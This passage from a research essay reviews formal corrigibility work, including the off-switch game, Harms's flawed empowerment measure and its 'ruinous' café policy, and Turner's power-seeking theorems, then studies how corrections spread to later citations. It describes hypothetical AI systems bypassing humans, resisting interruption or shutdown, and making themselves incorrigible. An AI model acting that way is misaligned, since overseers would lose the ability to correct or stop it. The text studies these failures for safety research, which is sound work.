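In all these games, the assistant bypasses the human because doing so raises the human's expected payoff, so calling this behaviour a failure is odd. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may omit some of what people care about, including perhaps keeping control. They don't know how often such situations arise outside their examples. They also keep the original game's other assumptions, including that there is a single round and that using the human's attention doesn't lower the payoff.

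A designer who wants deference in these situations can make it part of the goal. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent separate utilities for deference, preserving access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, weighted so that the safety terms take priority. Nayebi claims to prove that this agent is corrigible in the partially observable game. In the approach Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, deference instead follows from the agent's uncertainty about what the human wants.

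### Harms's measure of power

Harms also doubted that uncertainty would reliably make an AI defer to people. A robot in the off-switch game can learn enough about people to stop deferring to those who make mistakes. He wanted an AI that would wait for instructions even if it knew exactly what its user wanted.

In a 2024 series of posts, Harms proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. Such an AI would have no competing goal, such as curing cancer, that gave it a reason to resist interruption. Harms thought earlier researchers were wrong to try to assemble corrigibility from parts such as willingness to shut down. He compared this to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together.

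*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a review of the series, summarises his formal measure as empowerment times low impact. The empowerment part can be written as

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the environment, including the AI.
- v and v′ are two sets of values that the user might have, each drawn at random from a fixed distribution Q that favours simple values.
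- d is the outcome if the user really has the values v′ but acts as someone with the values v would.
- d′ is the outcome if the user has the values v′ and acts on them.
- v(d) and v(d′) are how good those outcomes are according to v.
- E is the average over all the random draws.

The first term measures how well a set of values is satisfied when the user's action expresses it. The second, a baseline, measures how well the same values are satisfied when the action expresses some other random set. If the user's actions make no difference, the two terms are equal and she has no power.

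Harms drew the values from Q rather than from the AI's best estimate of what the user wants. If he had used that estimate, the AI could have scored well by giving her what it already knew she wanted and ignoring her instructions. Because Q covers many possible values, he expected the AI to do best by finding out what her actions expressed and carrying that out.

Harms's measure also penalised the AI for changing the user's values, compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. This was the first part to draw criticism. A reader pointed out that the penalty would discourage the AI from even discussing the history of philosophy and would stop it from protecting people against manipulation by others. Harms agreed and added that such an AI might manipulate its users on behalf of outsiders who would otherwise have influenced them. He called this version obviously inadequate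 and suggested comparing values over only a short period.

### A policy that obeys only the wrong orders

The more serious fault was in the formula for power. Suppose Alice goes to a café run by an AI. She wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability. The drink she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. The AI can also burn down the café, which is worth −10 to her whichever drink she wants. The AI knows both what she orders and what she really wants.

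An obedient AI serves what she orders. A ruinous AI compares the order with her real preference, serves the drink if they differ and burns down the café if they match. The formula scores the two policies as follows, with each cell showing the first term minus the second:

| Real values v′ | Values v used for scoring | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
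| Tea | Coffee | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Coffee | Tea | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Coffee | Coffee | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The ruinous policy scores eleven times as much. In the first term of the second row, for example, Alice orders coffee although she wants tea, and the AI serves it. In the second term, she orders tea and the AI burns down the café, which lowers the baseline by 10. When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so the formula never counts the fire against the AI.

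Real customers usually order what they want, so the AI would burn down the café nearly every time. Harms described the same policy on a larger scale, where an AI that maximised the measure could make itself incorrigible and turn as much of the universe as possible into something people with typical values would hate.

Harms had considered the danger of the minus sign in 2024. He thought the AI couldn't do much to harm v in particular, because it can't see v when it produces the outcome in the second term, and he expected any damage to lower the first term as well. But an outcome can be terrible by almost any values, so the AI can harm v without seeing it. It can also confine most of the damage to the second term by comparing the user's action with her real preferences.

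Harms found the fault himself while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. The review had summarised his measure by 29 December 2024, and he was still explaining it to readers in early November 2025. The fault therefore went uncorrected for at least ten months, and for less than two years because he published the correction in 2025. None of the researchers who read his work had noticed it, though he said few people had scrutinised the mathematics and, as far as he knew, no colleague at his institute had examined it seriously. He added warnings to the original posts and apologised to readers he had misled.

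Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated their assumptions in or near the theorem, so critics could change one at a time and calculate what followed. The theorem still held after each of these tests, and its scope became clearer. Harms defined a measure but had no theorem about which policy would maximise it. A critic therefore had to look for a policy that scored higher than obedience, and finding one was enough to refute his main reason for using the measure. Harms warned readers that the measure almost certainly failed to capture what he meant by corrigibility, but the warning was too general to help them find the flaw.

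### Attempted repairs

The obvious repair is to delete the second term. In the café example, obedience then scores 1 and the ruinous policy scores −4.5. Harms worried that when the user's instructions were ambiguous, the AI might serve whatever values are most common under Q. If most of those values favour accumulating power, the AI might accumulate it until the user clarified her instructions.

Harms also considered a version that makes the user's real values in the second term independent of the values behind her action. The ruinous policy then scores only 0.25, against 0.5 for obedience. But the minus sign still raises the score for outcomes that people with other values would dislike. For example, when Alice orders tea, the AI could serve it and destroy all the coffee, an outcome worth 1 to a tea drinker and −10 to a coffee drinker. If it does the reverse when she orders coffee, this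 policy scores 5.5. Harms objected that this version was more complicated, kept the minus sign and didn't cleanly express what power means. He recommended abandoning his formalism except as a cautionary tale.

He still defends corrigibility as a target. He considers it much simpler than human values, and he thinks people are more likely to recover from a near miss, because a slightly flawed but mostly corrigible AI might help them find its flaws. But he would prefer that nobody build such a system until researchers are better at alignment.

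Conversations with John Wentworth and with Jeremy Gillen, who had helped refute the resampling theorem, made Harms less confident that a nearly corrigible AI could be made fully corrigible. He had used the image of a basin, in which such an AI rolls towards full corrigibility as people correct it. Gillen convinced him that this image obscures how two systems can behave almost equally well and still have very different internal designs. If no neural network could be perfectly corrigible but some came close, developers might have to start again with another kind of system to make the last improvement. One reader replied that they might never need that improvement, and that small training updates could be enough for an AI that does useful but limited work.

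Harms also came to expect that developers would run out of visible faults to fix long before the AI was reliably corrigible. Fixing a visible fault can leave its cause in place, and deploying a very capable AI to find out could be irreversible. He thought developers would need a good theory of how minds work to know which faults to look for before deployment.

In October 2025, Hudson found no existing specification of a goal that was both corrigible and competitive with non-corrigible goals. Hudson defines corrigibility more narrowly than Harms, counting a goal as corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. Hudson also proposes a way to transform other goals to meet that condition.

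## Whether the corrections reached later readers

Harms put warnings on his original posts after he found that his measure of corrigibility rewarded a ruinous policy. Anyone who opens those posts will see the warnings, but many readers learn of a result from a paper that cites it, a catalogue entry or a copy on another website, and the author usually can't edit those.

### Copies of the power-seeking paper

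Turner's work on power-seeking is available in several places, and a reader's impression of it depends on which one they find. The strongest correction is a notice Turner added on 16 May 2023 to the top of the forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He calls the post's picture of reward functions "cripplingly unrealistic" and expects the post to damage readers' intuitions about alignment unless they have first absorbed another of his posts, which argues that reward is not what a trained system aims for.

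The arXiv record has a milder notice. In its comments field, Turner and colleagues say they updated the paper after the conference accepted it, to point out that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced from real-world learned policies". The abstract has no such caveat. Still, the comments field is a good place for a notice, because other databases copy it along with the title and authors' names. For example, the library catalogue of the Czech Academy of Sciences includes the comment in its entry for the paper, which gives the publication year as 2019.

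The NeurIPS page has the 2021 abstract and no correction notice. That abstract differs from the arXiv one in only one phrase. In the conference version, Turner and colleagues mention speculation that agents would seek power "in pursuit of the objectives we specify for them". On arXiv, the phrase is "in pursuit of their objectives", which no longer implies that an agent adopts the goal its designers wrote down, an assumption Turner later rejected. Turner and colleagues may have changed the phrase for that reason, but a reader would have to compare the abstracts word by word to notice.

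DeepAI, a site that reposts arXiv abstracts, has an entry for the first version of *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), dated 3 December 2019. In the abstract, Turner reports a proof that optimal policies tend to seek power for "a wide class of reward function distributions". He does not mention the conditions on the environment that his counterexamples later showed were necessary, and nothing in the title, date or abstract suggests that a later version exists.

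The strongest correction is therefore on the least formal copy, while the conference page, which academic authors are most likely to cite, has none. People who read the whole paper will find a warning in its conclusion that learned policies are rarely optimal, but even they could easily miss some changes to the text. In the second arXiv version, Turner and colleagues wrote that a theorem showed that farsighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources. In the later text, they only conjecture this. Someone who took the claim from the second version would have to compare the two texts to learn that it was no longer presented as proven.

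### Copies of the natural latents posts

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a good stochastic natural latent always implies a comparable deterministic one. It relied on the resampling theorem, which was false. The LessWrong post now opens with a notice that a step in the proof "turned out to be invalid and we couldn't repair it", followed by a link to the new 2026 proof.

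GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, has served *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* both with and without this notice. The earlier copy lacks it and begins with the announcement. In that copy, Wentworth and Lorell predict that the result will be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". The clearest hint of trouble there is in the list of related posts below the text, which includes a January 2026 post by Gillen and Harwood whose title begins "Small Steps Towards Proving".

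That list helps date the copy but not the notice. The copy without a notice must have been made on or after 8 January 2026, when Gillen and Harwood's post appeared, so at least one mirror still presented the proof as sound about twelve weeks after its refutation. LessWrong itself may already have had a notice by then, since a mirror can update its list of links without updating the text. The copy with the notice lists Lorell's post of 11 August 2026. The words "1 year later" in the notice can't have been written much before that date, but the sentence before them could have been.

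The notice also doesn't identify the invalid step, and the text below it still says that an earlier post "showed that resampling conserves redundancy". To learn what failed, a reader has to follow the link to that post or the one to the new proof.

The correction to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, the September 2025 paper, is easier to use because it is hard to miss and makes clear which claim it withdraws. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that an earlier version of the paper was mediocre because it used stochastic latents, and that the August proof let them switch to deterministic ones "without sacrificing generality". Immediately after that phrase, they added an update saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

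But that update is now out of date. A GreaterWrong copy made after Lorell's August 2026 proof still describes the problem as open. Depending on the copy, a reader could correctly conclude that the first proof failed and a second succeeded, or wrongly conclude that Wentworth and Lorell proved the conjecture in 2025 or that nobody has proved it.

### Later works that use the original claims

Authors can update their own posts, but they can't control what other people write about their results. The table lists eleven later works that each use or discuss one of the four original claims. An insider is an author who also made the original claim or helped to correct it.

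| Later work | Original claim | By an insider? | Does it pass on the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth and Lorell, forum version of *Natural Latents* (2025) | Natural latents | Yes | Yes, in an update |
| *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) | Natural latents | Yes | Yes, treats the claim as unproved |
| *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) | Power-seeking | Yes | Yes, with a counterexample |
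| *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) | Power-seeking | Yes | Partly |
| Thorstad (2026) | Power-seeking | No | Yes, and adds objections |
| *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) | Coherence | Yes | No, argues for the original claim |
| *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) | Coherence | Yes | Yes, builds on it |
| *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) | Coherence | No | Partly, using Shah's objection |
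| *On Controllability of AI* (2020) | Good regulator | No | No |
| Virgo and colleagues (2025) | Good regulator | No | Partly, notes the restricted set-up |
| *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) | Good regulator | No | No |

Five of the six works by insiders report at least part of the correction. The sixth, *Why Not Subagents?*, leaves it out because Wentworth and Lorell, who knew of the dispute, disagreed with the correction. Three of the five works by outsiders report at least part of it.

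These works came from searches about the disputes, so they are not a random sample. Such searches find works that discuss a claim at length but tend to miss those that cite it in a single sentence, which are probably also the least likely to mention a correction. The list includes no textbooks or courses. Even if the five outsiders were a random sample, three out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

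The two works by outsiders that omit a correction both concern the good regulator theorem. *On Controllability of AI* appeared the year before Wentworth's critique, so its omission is understandable, but *From Maps to Metabolism* came out five years after the critique. Thobani's examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics contain the same mistake, but Thobani did not count how many authors avoid it.

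The correction to the good regulator theorem probably reached readers least often because of where people read about the theorem. The theorem's title is easy to remember and useful in many fields, whereas Wentworth published his correction on a forum for people interested in AI and rationality, and a paper from 1970 can't link to it. For natural latents, by contrast, both works in the table are by people who took part in the refutation or had their own theorem refuted, so they hardly test whether the refutation reached other readers.

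Turner and Tadepalli corrected one exaggeration of the power-seeking result while introducing another. In the abstract of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, they warn that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. But their summary of the 2021 result is that most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power "in fully observable environments", which omits the theorems' requirement that the environment have certain symmetries. Other people's summaries are likely to omit this condition too, given that Turner's own abstract does.

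### How often biomedical authors mention a retraction

Researchers in biomedicine have measured how often a correction reaches the people who cite a paper. In the largest of these studies, *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) found 7,813 papers tagged as retracted in the medical database PubMed in August 2020, and 169,434 citations to them.

To see what the citing authors wrote, Hsiao and Schneider used a collection of about two million open-access articles from May 2019. A program had already split the articles into sentences and linked each reference to the cited paper's identification number. Hsiao and Schneider found 48,134 sentences or table cells that cite a retracted paper. They counted a citation as coming after the retraction only if it appeared in a later calendar year, because authors need time to notice a retraction. Medical journals take a median of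 224 days from submission to publication, so an article published soon after a retraction was probably finished before it.

By this definition, 13,252 of the citing passages came after the retraction, and 722 of them, or 5.4%, acknowledged it. These 722 passages most often cited the retracted paper as related work or as an example of problematic science. Hsiao and Schneider also compared where in an article authors cite these papers and concluded that retraction had not changed how people use them.

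Retraction reduces citations. An earlier study that Hsiao and Schneider describe compared equal periods before and after retraction for 250 articles, and 240 had fewer citations afterwards. Many authors evidently learn of a retraction and stop citing the paper. The 5.4% figure covers only those who keep citing it, so it underestimates how many people learn of the retraction. The table in the previous section has the same limitation, because it would not include someone who read Wentworth's critique and dropped the good regulator theorem from a draft.

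Hsiao and Schneider also collected rates from earlier studies, which vary widely:

| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Share that mention the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 54 papers on a radiology imaging method | 559 | 1.1% |
| 265 papers in the MEDLINE database | 4,917 | 4.1% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16.0% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
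| Wakefield's *Lancet* paper, 2005–2010 | 322 | 38.2% |
| Wakefield's *Lancet* paper, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

The high rates come from famous cases, namely Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism and the two Covid-19 papers, which were in the news. For other retracted papers, usually only about one in twenty later citations mentions the retraction. Many later citations are also positive about the retracted work, including 69% in the dentistry study and 91% in the psychology study.

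Wang, Mccullough and Su (2022), in *Continued Use of Retracted Publications*, looked at 77 retracted articles that experts had recommended to other researchers in a literature database. They too found that most continued use did not mention the retraction. An expert's recommendation can keep sending readers to an article after the journal has withdrawn it.

A reader can also pick up a retracted result without seeing a reference to the original paper. Jodi Schneider followed one retracted paper in respiratory medicine and found that only 5 of its 112 later citations mentioned the retraction. According to Lab Manager, more than 41% of the rest described the paper in detail. Schneider and her co-authors then examined the 161 papers that cited 35 of these detailed descriptions. In 23 of them, the authors relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly, so a search for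 citations of that paper would have missed them. The same is likely to happen with the good regulator theorem. A student who learns from a robotics guide that every regulator needs a model has little reason to look up the 1970 paper, let alone a critique of it.

### Retracted papers and narrowed theorems

The alignment and biomedical figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that alignment researchers pass on corrections ten times as often as biomedical researchers do. The biomedical studies counted individual citations, often hundreds or thousands, whereas the table of later works counts a few documents and gives credit for partial corrections. The two sets of corrections also differ.

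Research on retraction starts from a list of retracted articles. In *Characterization of Publications on Post-Retraction Citation of Retracted Articles*, Schneider, Proescholdt and colleagues found 386 items about retraction in three databases. The studies among them could rely on formal notices that identify the withdrawn article and give a date. LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum have no retraction database. People cite posts there by hyperlink, often in another post or a comment, and no standard identifier connects references to the same work. To repeat Hsiao and Schneider's study on these forums, someone would first have to read through the posts and decide which ones count as corrected.

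They would also need a date for each correction. Turner revised or annotated his power-seeking post at least four times between December 2019 and May 2023. A 2022 paper that cites the post comes after most of these changes but before the notice at the top, so whether it missed a correction depends on which change is meant.

With a retracted paper, a researcher can usually look for a word such as "retracted" near the citation. A narrowed claim requires more judgement, because citing it without a caveat may be perfectly correct. Consider three sentences that an author might write about the 2021 theorems:

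- "In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open." This is accurate and needs no warning.
- "Turner and colleagues proved that advanced AI systems will resist shutdown." This is an overreading, and the conclusion of the paper itself contradicts it.
- "Optimal policies tend to seek power." This is the title of the paper. It is fair if the reader knows that "tend to" has a technical meaning, and misleading if they take it as a prediction about trained systems.

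Careful people could disagree about the last one. They could also disagree about a paper that cites the coherence theorems without mentioning Thornley, since its authors may have read his critique and found it unconvincing. Few people would use that argument to defend a paper withdrawn for invented data.

In the case of natural latents, an author who has cited the August 2025 post since August 2026 for the existence of a deterministic latent has made a true claim but cited a failed proof. A count modelled on retractions would include this as an error that had spread, although only the reference and the size of the constant might be wrong.

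Wakefield's paper is the closest case in the biomedical data to a claim that was first narrowed and later withdrawn. The *Lancet* retracted part of it in 2004 and the rest in 2010. From 2005 to 2010, 38% of citations to the paper mentioned a retraction, and afterwards 72% did. This is consistent with people being more likely to mention a complete retraction than a partial one, but the case was also much more notorious by 2011, and it is only one paper.

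Mathematics would be a better comparison than biomedicine, because mathematicians' errors are more often honest mistakes in proofs. But counting errata in mathematics journals would only measure how often corrections appear, not how many later authors notice them. A more relevant study could trace later citations of the mathematical papers in Rao and colleagues' collection of papers withdrawn from arXiv. It would still leave out narrowed theorems such as Turner's, because their authors replaced the papers instead of withdrawing them.
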